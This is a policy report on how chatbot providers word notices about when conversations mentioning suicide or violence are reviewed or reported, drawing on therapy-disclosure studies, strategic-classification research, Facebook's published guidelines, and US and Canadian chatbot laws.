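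*Effects of consent form information on self-disclosure* (1997) reports an experiment that varied which psychological problem a research consent form named as the study's subject, and what follow-up it described for people whose answers indicated distress. Participants then completed questionnaires on anxiety, depression and general distress. Men who believed the study was about depression reported fewer symptoms of depression, and a weaker general tendency to be anxious, when the form described a more intrusive follow-up.

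This study comes closer to testing a trigger statement than most of the therapy research, because the form told people what would follow from their answers and the researchers measured the answers themselves. However, the effect was limited to one group of men, and a subgroup result is more likely to be a fluke than a result across the whole sample. Half of the participants also couldn't correctly answer questions about what the form had told them, so the study may understate the effect on those who took the information in.

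Therapy consent forms are often harder to read than they need to be. Lamont-Mills, Christensen and Moses (2018), in *Confidentiality and informed consent in counselling and psychotherapy*, searched for studies published between 2007 and 2017. One study they found measured the readability of consent documents used by American psychologists, and 94% of the documents scored as difficult. They found no studies focused on how well clients understand confidentiality or on how therapists check that understanding. An earlier paper, *The Adult Clients Conception Of Confidentiality* (McGuire and Blau, 1985), found that patients generally couldn't distinguish privacy as an ethical idea from privacy as a legal one.

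A small change in wording can still make a large difference to what people do. Appelbaum and colleagues describe a study at a community mental health centre, where every patient who was simply asked to release information to state agencies agreed. Of 363 patients who were also told they could refuse, 65% refused. The study shows how easily people consent when nobody mentions that they can refuse. Unlike the people in most of these surveys, the patients were making a real decision, though it was about whether to release information rather than what to tell a therapist.

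Who will receive the information also matters. Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 58 psychiatric outpatients in Pittsburgh about disclosures made without their permission. Only 5% objected to their therapist consulting another therapist, but 39% objected to disclosure to family members, 43% to courts and 76% to employers. Only two of the 58 wanted their therapist to tell nobody. The phrase "We may share your information" could therefore worry people about recipients the provider would never contact. Naming a sister or an ambulance service might reassure some users, while naming the police would probably frighten others.

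### Why people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists

Many people in therapy never mention their suicidal thoughts. *Non disclosing youth* reports a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional; 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts.

Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist to explain why in their own words. The most common fear was hospitalisation, which 56 clients mentioned. Twelve worried about medication, nine about other people finding out, and four about their career or education. Some had several of these fears because they expected a hospital stay to lead to the rest.

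When the same people chose from a list of reasons, 73% selected practical consequences, compared with 14% of clients who had been dishonest with a therapist about something else. Many also selected shame, but few had mentioned it unprompted. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), which appears to draw on part of the same survey, similarly reports that 70% of 66 clients who hid suicidal thoughts cited practical consequences outside therapy.

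These clients' answers suggest that many overestimated the risk of hospitalisation, though Blanchard didn't test whether they knew what would lead to it. Nine of the 56 who feared hospitalisation also thought they were unlikely to kill themselves. One client had learned that therapists can discuss suicide with someone who isn't at "immediate risk", but she didn't know what her therapist would consider immediate: "A week, a month, a year?" Without a time limit, the criterion didn't help her decide what to say.

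Earlier research also found that patients overestimate how readily psychiatrists break confidentiality. In one survey that Appelbaum and colleagues review, 76 psychotherapy patients rated how likely a psychiatrist would be to do so in particular situations. Their estimates were significantly higher than psychiatrists' own, and 22% of the patients had put off seeking therapy because they feared disclosure. A vague notice does not correct such estimates, and it may raise them by leaving the reader to imagine the worst.

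Other clients in Blanchard's survey knew the system well. Some had been in hospital, found it traumatic, and hid their thoughts to avoid going back. A clearer explanation wouldn't reassure someone whose fear is accurate, and might even persuade her that she was right to keep quiet.

Blanchard also asked 64 of the clients what their therapist could do to help them be more honest. Half wanted some kind of assurance about reporting:

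- 20 wanted the therapist to promise not to report their thoughts
- 8 wanted the therapist to explain in advance what would trigger a report
- 4 wanted a say in the decision

Ten of the 64 would have been more open if the therapist had asked them directly, and 13 said that nothing would help.

These numbers only modestly support detailed notices. Blanchard recommends explaining the triggers carefully at the start of therapy, but far more clients asked for a promise that they wouldn't be reported than for an explanation. Those clients wanted a different policy, which a more detailed notice can't provide.

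For some of these clients, however, a specific notice could contain the promise they wanted. "We never contact anyone only because you wish you were dead" would probably reassure someone who has such thoughts but no intention of acting on them. Someone with a plan for tonight would learn from the same notice that the promise doesn't cover him. Most of the increase in openness is therefore likely to come from people at lower risk. That is still worthwhile, because these people can suffer for years without ever attempting suicide.

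Blanchard recruited participants through advertisements and didn't measure how severe their suicidal thoughts were, so the answers may not represent people close to an attempt. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* is more relevant to that group. Researchers interviewed patients at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US healthcare organisation, who had denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire at a medical visit and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason they gave for not disclosing suicidal thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

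Fear of consequences seems to depend on who is listening. Blanchard cites a survey of 558 college students who had seriously considered suicide and told nobody. Only 7% of their reasons for not telling anyone concerned repercussions such as forced treatment or removal from college. Blanchard attributes this to the students thinking about everyone they might have told, including friends and family, whereas the therapy clients were thinking of someone who could send them to hospital.

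General education about suicide may not remove the fear of hospitalisation. Blanchard also describes a study of 854 Colorado high-school students who had taken part in a suicide education programme. Afterwards, 48% said this fear would probably stop them from seeking care if they became suicidal. Students can learn to recognise warning signs and find help without learning what a counsellor would do with a particular remark.

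In all of this work, people explained why they had stayed silent or predicted what would make them speak. Blanchard didn't give some clients a clear account of the triggers and compare their disclosures with those of other clients. Clients may believe that an explanation would make them more honest, yet still say nothing after getting one. They may also not know why they kept quiet.

### From therapists to chatbots

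*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) examines how people think about privacy when they use general chatbots for mental health. Many participants assumed that no unauthorised party would care about what they had written. They treated the chatbot as an accessible place to vent rather than a formal practitioner. Participants also admitted that they knew little about how companies process, store or share such information.

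*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) likewise found that a sense of privacy draws many people to chatbots to talk about their feelings, and describes that sense as illusory. One participant, who was particularly aware of companies' privacy policies, used Claude almost exclusively for mental health, citing ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's better privacy protections. But a company can use data carefully and still report threats to the police, as Anthropic did with the woman in Florida, and users who choose a chatbot for its privacy protections may not realise this.

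Neither study was designed to compare trigger statements, but together with the therapy research they suggest how users might react to one. A user who thinks nobody will ever read her messages resembles Kobocow's pupils, who assumed confidentiality until they were told otherwise. An honest notice will probably make her more cautious at first, however the provider words it. A user who fears that any mention of suicide will bring the police is more like Blanchard's clients, and a specific notice could make her more open. The overall effect depends partly on how many users of each kind a chatbot has. Users who assume privacy may be more common, since people who expect the police have a good reason to stay away.

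A provider would be uncomfortable if its users disclosed less once they knew when their chats could be reviewed or reported. But their earlier openness would have depended on a misunderstanding, and a news story about a police referral could end it much more abruptly than a notice would. A user who first learns about human review from such a story may also doubt everything else the company has told her. With specific wording, the provider could limit the drop in disclosure by showing users how much they can still say without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

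A trigger statement may also change how users see the chatbot. Telling it about suicidal thoughts carries little obvious risk while it appears to be a program that can only reply. Once users learn that the provider can send an ambulance, the chatbot becomes more like the therapists in Blanchard's survey. Fear of consequences, which barely mattered to the college students who had told nobody, could then become a common reason to stay silent. The change may be smaller for dedicated mental-health products, whose users may already expect an emergency procedure.

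People may also tell a machine things that they would hide from a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may no longer have had the thoughts by then, but such a large difference suggests that many were reluctant to tell a person. If so, the sentence about staff reading conversations could discourage disclosure more than any other part of a chatbot's notice, even among users who have no reason to fear the police. Research on therapy is of little help here, because therapy clients already know that a person is listening.

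On the other hand, people in distress may pay little attention to any notice. Several participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* felt they had nowhere else to turn, which made them more willing to skip privacy checks. A notice might therefore affect people in the most danger much less than people calm enough to weigh it up. A detailed notice would then be less likely to deter someone in a crisis from disclosing, but people in crisis, who most need to know what will happen, would also be the least likely to find out.

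A chatbot provider is in a good position to test the effect of detail. It could randomly show users either a brief notice or a detailed one, as long as both were accurate and described the same policy. Both notices could link to the full text, so that nobody was denied the information. The provider couldn't ethically repeat the comparison between limited and unlimited confidentiality, because it would have to promise some users confidentiality they don't have.

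Such an experiment would need far more people than the early ones had. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of users who see the brief notice mention suicidal thoughts during the following month, and that the detailed notice lowers this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 13,500 users in each group, whereas Woods and McNamara had about 20. A widely used chatbot could easily have enough users, but a small mental-health app might have to work with others.

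The provider should count different kinds of disclosure separately: passing thoughts of death, past self-harm, current plans, threats and accounts of abuse. A single total could hide a rise in one kind and a fall in another. The provider should also record how many people leave after reading each notice, since someone who closes the app discloses nothing. Conversations don't include what people decided not to type, so independent researchers would need to survey a sample of users anonymously about whether they had held anything back, and why.

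## Whether published triggers help people evade safety responses

Some users who read a detailed notice might keep talking but word their messages to avoid a safety response. Suppose a provider announces that it will call an ambulance if a user says he intends to end his life within the next 24 hours. A man who plans to die tonight, and doesn't want anyone to stop him, now knows what to leave out. He can tell the chatbot how unhappy he is without meeting the stated condition, and the staff who read his messages will see no reason to send help. If the notice had mentioned only a "risk of serious harm", he would have had to guess what would trigger a response, and he might have said enough for staff to send help in time to save his life.

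The objection is stronger when someone other than the user is in danger. If a man who plans to shoot a colleague learns from the notice how much he can write before anyone reports him, the colleague bears the risk. One death could outweigh much reassurance for users who would never hurt anyone. The provider can't take the information back once people have read it.

### Four users and two notices

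A suicidal woman who fears the police may already be evading safety responses under a vague notice. She can't tell which remarks are safe, so she avoids the subject or plays it down, as many therapy clients do because they fear being hospitalized. With a detailed notice, she could talk about passing thoughts of death without that fear. But if she later makes a plan, she will know that mentioning it could bring an ambulance, and she may keep it to herself. The provider loses a chance to send help only if she would have mentioned the plan under the vague notice.

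Someone planning violence has the most to gain from detail. A clear notice probably won't make him more open, because he isn't looking for reassurance. But he learns little from a notice like "We report threats to kill". *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) points out that some factors are so obviously relevant to a decision that people don't need to be told. For those factors, only details of how they count can make evasion easier. "We report threats only if they name a victim and a date" would give him that kind of detail.

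A man who makes joking threats to a chatbot might stop once he knows that staff could take them literally. This would save reviewers time without hiding any danger. A novelist might drop a violent scene if the notice is vague but keep it if the notice explains how reviewers treat fiction. The provider can't safely exempt all fiction, though, because reviewers can't always tell a story from a plan.

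A teenager who reads that his parents may hear about "possible signs of acute distress" might hide his panic about an exam as well as his suicidal thoughts. If the notice said that only a suicide plan or recent self-harm leads to an alert, he could be open about the exam, but he would also know exactly what to hide. In most families, hiding a plan or self-harm would be a serious loss, since parents can't help with something they never hear about. That may not hold if a parent is violent and an alert would put the teenager in more danger.

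### One rule for users, another for staff

A provider might hope to avoid the problem by publishing a vague notice and giving its reviewers detailed criteria. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, analyses a similar arrangement in criminal law. Conduct rules guide the public ("do not steal"), while decision rules guide officials ("punish thieves"). Dan-Cohen imagines "acoustic separation", in which the public and the officials sit in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules.

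The defence of duress shows why such a world might be attractive. Lawmakers want people to obey the law even under pressure, but they want judges to spare a defendant who gave in to a threat that the judges themselves might have given in to. In the soundproof world, the public would hear about the prohibition, but only judges would hear about the defence. In the real world, people who know about the defence may feel freer to commit the crime.

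Dan-Cohen argues that real legal systems achieve some of this separation by sending different messages to the public and to officials. The blog Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of judges who declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse ignorant defendants in technical language that most people can't follow. Dan-Cohen presents this as an interpretation of the law and doesn't endorse the practice, which he thinks involves inescapable moral dilemmas.

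A chatbot company does something similar when it publishes a flexible test while its reviewers follow more detailed internal criteria. But in the duress example the hidden rule is the more lenient one, and Dan-Cohen remarks that people are unlikely to complain when an expected punishment doesn't come. A user who thought she could safely mention a suicide plan has good reason to complain if police then come to her door. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend if the internal criteria are more lenient than the published test suggests.

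Even then, secrecy can backfire. Strict wording that may deter crime in a criminal law may, in a chatbot's notice, deter people from mentioning suicide. If staff call an ambulance only when an attempt is imminent, the provider has good reason to tell users so. The analogy with duress works better for people planning violence, because a provider loses little if those people believe it will report every threat.

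The separation is also hard to maintain. Dan-Cohen acknowledges that people might guess officials' rules from patterns in the officials' decisions. Chatbot users can read news reports about referrals, and OpenAI's internal argument over ten cases reached the press.

### What it costs to change one's words

Computer scientists have modelled how people respond to a test they know. In Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which labels every case +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). A player called Contestant starts with case *x* and can change it to *y* at a cost of *c(x, y)*. Contestant chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

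*f(y) − c(x, y)*.

A rejected Contestant gains 2 by moving from −1 to +1, so the Contestant changes the case only if doing so costs less than 2. For example, children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy an attic full of unread books.

For a chatbot, "accepted" would mean that no safety response follows. Typing different words takes almost no effort, but the user may lose something by changing the message. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a malicious link also defeats the purpose of the message. A woman who wants to talk about her suicidal thoughts loses the conversation she came for if she hides them. A man planning an attack may not need to discuss it at all, so he could lose much less by hiding it.

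Jury can also prepare for these changes. If a school expects parents to buy 50 extra books, it could raise its threshold by 50. In the spam experiment, a classifier designed for such changes was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the researchers' estimates of how hard gaming would be were somewhat wrong. A chatbot provider could likewise set its software to flag milder language, but its staff would then read more private conversations from people who weren't disguising anything.

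This kind of design has limits. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for some cost functions, but proved that for cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the problem to local optima, which are classifiers that no small adjustment can improve. No algorithm can always find even one of these efficiently unless two classes of problems, P and PLS, are the same. These are worst-case results, so a particular provider may still do well, but it can't count on design to prevent evasion.

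Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details of a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer them from its results, though they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. In their model, Contestant knows the exact classifier and always wants acceptance, whereas a user who reads a trigger statement knows only a general description and may partly hope that someone will step in.

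### When secrecy helps, and whom

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as changing one's behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm without changing the quality its designers want to estimate. The designers can respond by collecting more data, making the algorithm more complex, changing it often, relying on traits that people can't easily alter, or revealing less about how it works. US police can't rely much on secrecy, because they must document and explain their reasons for every arrest and for most stops and searches. The constitutional rules behind this duty don't bind a private chatbot company.

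Bambauer and Zarsky argue that people with the most to lose have the strongest incentive to adapt, which is a reason to worry about detailed notices. When large criminal groups learn how police choose which cars to search, more of the searches fall on petty criminals and innocent drivers. If people planning violence learned to disguise their messages, a chatbot's reviewers might similarly spend more of their time on jokes and angry exaggeration.

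But secrecy keeps some people more ignorant than others. Gaming takes information, time and effort, and Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be generally better at it. A determined person could learn a good deal about a provider's practice from news reports and court records, while a frightened user who looks only at the notice would learn none of it. A vague notice may therefore do more to confuse frightened users than to stop people who are determined to evade a safety response. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that the overall effect of gaming depends on the context and on how much weight a policymaker gives to autonomy, accuracy, efficiency and the fair distribution of burdens.

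Cofone and Strandburg are more sceptical about secrecy. They argue that disclosing information about an algorithm can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

- the algorithm relies on evidence that is only loosely connected to what matters
- the disclosure concerns features that people can change
- changing those features is worth the cost
- the change gets people a better result without making them deserve it

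Chatbots meet the first two conditions more easily than most of the systems Cofone and Strandburg discuss. Cofone and Strandburg consider false information a minor problem because lenders and employers can often check what people say against other records, such as an applicant's university grades. A chatbot provider has little evidence except the user's own words, which are loosely connected to danger and easy to change. Cofone and Strandburg's optimism about disclosure therefore doesn't fully apply to trigger statements.

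The last two conditions depend much more on the user. Someone who wants to discuss suicidal thoughts gives up a lot by hiding them. The man who stops making joke threats doesn't hide any danger, so he doesn't meet the last condition. Cofone and Strandburg add that people sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes by outwitting it, as a job applicant might do by concealing details that would expose her to bias. The teenager who avoids an alert to a violent parent could be another example.

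They also warn that decision makers may exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny. A chatbot provider has a motive to do so, because vague wording makes it hard for anyone to show that the provider broke its own rules, whether or not the wording prevents evasion.

### Criteria that give the signals away

Much of the disagreement about secrecy depends on what a provider would publish. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an algorithm that helps officials decide on parole by predicting whether a prisoner will be arrested again. A prisoner couldn't manipulate the algorithm just by knowing what it predicts, because he would also need to know which facts it uses and something about how it combines them. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think decision makers can generally disclose what an algorithm predicts, and can often disclose the facts it uses while keeping their exact weights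 secret, as banks and credit bureaus do.

A published criterion usually describes what the provider is trying to predict, not the facts its software uses or how it weighs them. Users who read "We call an ambulance if we believe you are about to kill yourself" learn what the provider is worried about, but not which phrases or patterns the software looks for or what score sends a conversation to a reviewer. Publishing those signals could make the software much less effective.

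The distinction does not hold when the criterion describes the user's words. "We call an ambulance if you say you will end your life within the next 24 hours" is a criterion, but it also reveals what the software or reviewer will look for. A detailed example can do the same, especially if users take it as the minimum needed for a response.

Criteria that users can check against their own messages make the outcome easiest to predict, and they are also the easiest to evade. A criterion based on the danger itself reveals less to an evader but leaves an honest user less sure of what she can say.

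Human review reduces the conflict somewhat. As Cofone and Strandburg note, an unmodified algorithm always gives the same result for the same data, while a person may notice that someone is gaming the system and discount what they say. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation may realise that a user is in danger even though no single message meets the published criterion. This works only if the notice leaves staff free to act on what they see.

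Many other details would barely help someone evade detection. A provider can say whether a person reads flagged conversations, whether an ambulance or the police will come, what information it passes on, and whether it tells the user first. Learning these things might lead someone to stay silent, but it wouldn't show them how to disguise a plan. The evasion objection therefore applies mainly to publishing exactly what danger and evidence trigger a response, and gives providers little reason to be vague about what happens after that.

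### How many people each notice would find

A detailed notice could make some people disguise their messages and encourage others to speak up. A small model shows how these effects might balance. Suppose that 1,000 users are at serious risk of killing themselves or someone else. The number the provider detects is

1,000 × share who speak of it × share of those who do not disguise it × detection rate.

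The detection rate is the share of undisguised disclosures that the provider recognises as serious. In this simplified model, the provider misses every disguised disclosure. All the figures below are invented.

| Notice | Share who speak of it | Share who do not disguise it | Detection rate | People detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 285 |
| Detailed, with no change in disclosure | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 255 |
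| Detailed, with more disclosure | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 306 |

If the detailed notice doesn't lead anyone else to speak, the provider misses 30 people it would have detected under the vague notice. If the share who speak rises to 0.60, it detects 21 more than under the vague notice. The two notices detect the same number when the share who speak is 285 ÷ (1,000 × 0.85 × 0.60), or about 0.56. About six more people in every hundred therefore have to speak to offset a rise in disguise from 5% to 15% of those who speak.

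The detection rate doesn't affect the break-even point as long as it is the same under both notices. But publishing detection signals would probably lower the detection rate under the detailed notice. If it fell to 0.45 and the other figures for that notice stayed the same, disclosure would have to rise from 0.50 to about 0.75 to break even. A provider could plausibly hope for a rise to 0.56, but 0.75 would be very ambitious.

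The total number of people detected can also rise while the provider detects fewer of those planning violence. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people are planning violence and the other 980 are suicidal. Under the vague notice, the provider detects about six of the 20 and 279 of the 980. Under the detailed notice, the same number of people planning violence talk, but half of them disguise their plans, so the provider detects three. If 60% of the suicidal users speak up and 15% of those disguise what they say, it detects about 300 of them.

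The provider would then detect about 21 more suicidal people and three fewer people planning violence. These numbers can't be compared by count alone, because one attacker might kill several people, while many of the 21 might have survived without help. A provider could reasonably be more specific about suicide than about violence, because clarity about suicide is more likely to bring users forward and less likely to endanger others.

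Disclosure can also help people the provider doesn't detect. If 600 people speak instead of 500, the extra hundred may get a sympathetic reply or a crisis line number, even if no reviewer sees their messages. But some people the provider does detect may get a police visit that makes things worse, and the model counts that visit as a success, just as it counts a welcome ambulance.

The therapy research is only weak evidence about which row is more realistic. Nowell and Spruill's participants' stated willingness to disclose was no different after a detailed account than after a brief one. If chatbot users at serious risk responded the same way, disclosure would stay near 0.50 and the detailed notice would lead to fewer people being detected.

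None of the theoretical works above measures the model's three shares for chatbots. OpenAI's referral total isn't enough to calculate them either, because it excludes people who stayed silent, disguised a plan, or disclosed one that the company missed.

Disguise is probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a successful disguise looks like an ordinary conversation. A provider could estimate its detection rate by having trained staff read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag. But this would expose many more private conversations to human readers and would still miss the best disguises. Anonymous surveys of users would help less here, since people planning violence have little reason to answer honestly.

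### Facebook's published rules

Facebook faced a similar choice about its rules for posts. Until April 2018, it published only a shorter, more broadly worded version of its staff's guidelines, according to Fortune's *Facebook tries to bring more transparency to opaque set of guidelines* (2018). Cheddar's *Facebook wants to be more transparent with its content policy* reports that the company had said it kept the full version private so that users wouldn't game the system.

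Facebook then reversed its position. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) announced that users could now read the internal guidelines and appeal decisions on individual posts. The published text was 27 pages long and covered topics including violent threats and self-harm, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Facebook makes its community guidelines public and introduces an appeals process* (2018). Bickert explained that reviewers were already using these standards. Facebook was therefore publishing criteria for human decisions, which are much closer to a detailed trigger statement than to a list of detection signals.

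Bickert, who was Facebook's vice president of global policy management, told reporters that people should understand where the company draws its lines, according to The National's *Facebook reveals secret guidelines used to police extremist content*. Fortune reports that she also wanted to clarify what the company meant by terms such as "bullying" and "threat". Cheddar links the decision to publish the guidelines to Facebook's attempt to regain public trust after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.

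The announcement and the news reports came too early to show whether evasion rose afterwards. Facebook evidently decided that the benefits of publication were worth the risk, but other companies can't tell from that decision how large the risk was.

Even a rise or fall in evasion after Facebook published its guidelines in 2018 would be hard to interpret, because the Guardian had published leaked documents believed to contain the rules a year earlier. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), the rules allowed some threats of violence to stay up as long as they weren't too specific. Anyone determined to stay just short of that line could have learned about it from the leak. Hardt and colleagues doubt secrecy because of leaks like this.

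Facebook was also changing its enforcement. Fortune reports that it had about 10,000 people working on safety and security, including 7,500 moderators, and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2018. A larger staff might have found more evasion even if users evaded no more than before. Bickert said the company also had to keep revising its rules because the way people communicate changes. A simple comparison of the months before and after publication could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of publication.

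Chatbots' safety checks may also be easier to evade than Facebook's. Other people often see a threat posted on a social network and can report it even if it falls just short of breaking a published rule. Usually nobody else sees what a user writes to a chatbot, so a disguised threat that gets past the provider's software may never reach a person who could recognise it.

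## What laws and proposed laws require providers to publish

Facebook chose to publish its rules, but lawmakers in several US states and in Canada have begun to limit that choice for chatbot providers. A law can require a provider to have a protocol for messages about suicide or violence, to publish that protocol, or to state the threshold at which it will tell someone outside the conversation about the user. The US laws described below allow a provider to publish a protocol without stating such a threshold.

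### Crisis-line protocols in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The bill may well cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT, since many people also use it for companionship.

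The operator must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The operator must also publish "details on the protocol" on its website.

The statute doesn't define "details". An operator could probably comply with a sentence such as "When a user mentions suicide, our chatbot gives them the number of a crisis line." That sentence describes a step inside the conversation, which this report doesn't count as a trigger. The statute doesn't clearly require the operator to disclose that staff may read the exchange, or that a parent or the police may hear about it.

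From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include the number of crisis referrals the chatbot made and the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts. "Responding" could include human review or a call to emergency services, so officials may learn more than users do. The office must post "data from" the reports online, but the statute doesn't specify whether that includes the protocols or only the numbers. The number of crisis referrals would show how often the software reacted, but not whether any of those conversations led to a police visit.

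Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to tell users which ones. Someone injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A user who felt misled by a sparse description would have to persuade a court that the law's word "details" required more than the operator published, and that the missing information had injured her.

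New York's law requires providers to publish even less. Section 1701 of its General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bans AI companions that lack a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service such as 988. The section doesn't require providers to publish anything, so a user may first learn of the protocol when she sees the referral.

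A bill that passed the New York Assembly in March 2025 would also have required a protocol for possible physical or financial harm to others, according to Plural Policy's *A 6767* (2025). Section 1701 covers neither kind of harm, so it doesn't apply to the man who bought a gun after Mark Ellis ruined his life.

### Filed policies in Utah, published ones in Washington

The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) deals specifically with mental-health chatbots. According to the National Law Review, it requires them to disclose that they are AI before a user first gains access, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

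Utah encourages suppliers to write a policy by offering them a legal defence against certain claims. To qualify, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, a supplier must have created, maintained and implemented a written policy that meets the statute's requirements, filed it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection, and been following it at the time of the alleged violation.

The last condition resembles Fuller's demand that officials apply the code they announce. But filing a policy with a regulator doesn't show it to users. The condition may also encourage suppliers to draft cautiously, because a promise to call an ambulance within ten minutes is easier to break than a promise of an "appropriate response".

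Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures*). The law requires operators to have reasonable methods for identifying suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). They must also refer users to crisis resources through "automated or human-mediated" responses (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026).

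Washington is more specific than California about publication. LexBlog reports that operators must disclose their protocol on their websites and in their apps, including the safeguards for detecting and responding to crisis messages and the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft from the Washington State Legislature mentioned only websites. Adding apps is useful because few people look for a company's safety page before they start using its chatbot.

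If staff help respond under the protocol, an operator could hardly omit them from the published details. But the protocol need only provide a crisis referral, so an operator could automate the referral and describe it fully without mentioning a separate team that reads flagged conversations and contacts the police.

Read literally, the duty to publish detection safeguards could extend to the phrases and scores that the software uses, which could help users evade detection. An operator could probably comply by saying that software looks for talk of suicide, which would reveal little. Still, the law is more explicit about detection, which interests people who want to avoid a response, than about who might contact the user's family or the police.

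Oregon passed a similar law in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts Washington and Oregon, where operators must publish their annual reports online, with California, where operators send the report to the Office of Suicide Prevention. California separately requires operators to publish details of the protocol on their websites, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

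### False promises and unclear notices

More general laws also affect what providers can tell users. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A statement or omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling company that had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with advertisers such as Facebook. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

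A chatbot provider would run a similar risk if it promised "nobody reads your conversations" while its staff reviewed flagged ones. A provider that advertised private conversations without mentioning human review might also run that risk. But a regulator would find it much harder to challenge "We may share your information if we believe there is a risk of serious harm", because that sentence is true whether the provider reports ten users or ten thousand.

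Regulators' requests for clearer warnings haven't always covered when providers report or escalate conversations. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies to warn users about sycophantic and delusional answers. Those warnings would cover the chatbot's answers, not who may read the user's messages.

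European law is stricter about vagueness. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to explain in clear and plain language how and why it uses personal data, and to name the recipients or at least the categories of recipients. In 2018, European data protection regulators advised companies to avoid words such as "may" and "might" in these explanations. A provider with users in the EU would therefore have trouble defending a notice that mentioned only "sharing where appropriate".

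Even so, a provider might satisfy these duties with the statement "We analyse messages to prevent serious harm and pass some of them to the police", which doesn't specify which messages qualify. The regulation's definition of recipients also excludes authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry. That exclusion probably fits a police request better than a referral the company makes on its own initiative. The EU's AI Act requires providers to let people know they are talking to a machine, which is a separate matter.

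### What Canada's Bill C-34 would make public

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) comes closer than any of these laws to requiring a published threshold. It would regulate social media services and chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapeutic support. The law would apply above a number of users set by the government, which could also add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk of harm. A small mental-health app might therefore not be covered unless the government added it.

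Section 51 of the proposed Digital Safety Act would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses "a suicidal ideation", an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. A user's stated wish not to have woken up might be enough, because the test for suicidal ideation requires no plan or intent.

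The bill would require two public documents. The first is a set of user guidelines, which must be accessible, easy to use, and describe the measures the operator takes when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone. A police report is arguably one of those measures, so operators that make such reports should probably mention them. But an operator can describe a measure without stating the criteria for taking it, so "We may notify the authorities in serious cases" might be enough.

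Users could also take concerns about these measures to a "resource person", whose contact details the operator must make easy to find. This could let chatbot users ask what "danger" means, as a therapist's client can. However, the bill requires the resource person only to receive concerns and direct users to other resources, so users might not get an explanation of the criteria.

The second document is the digital safety plan, which the operator must submit to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish in an easy-to-read format. It must cover the "criteria and processes, if any" that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. If the operator has notified the police, the plan must give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances.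 The public would learn more from the number and the agency names alone than it does from OpenAI's single quarterly total.

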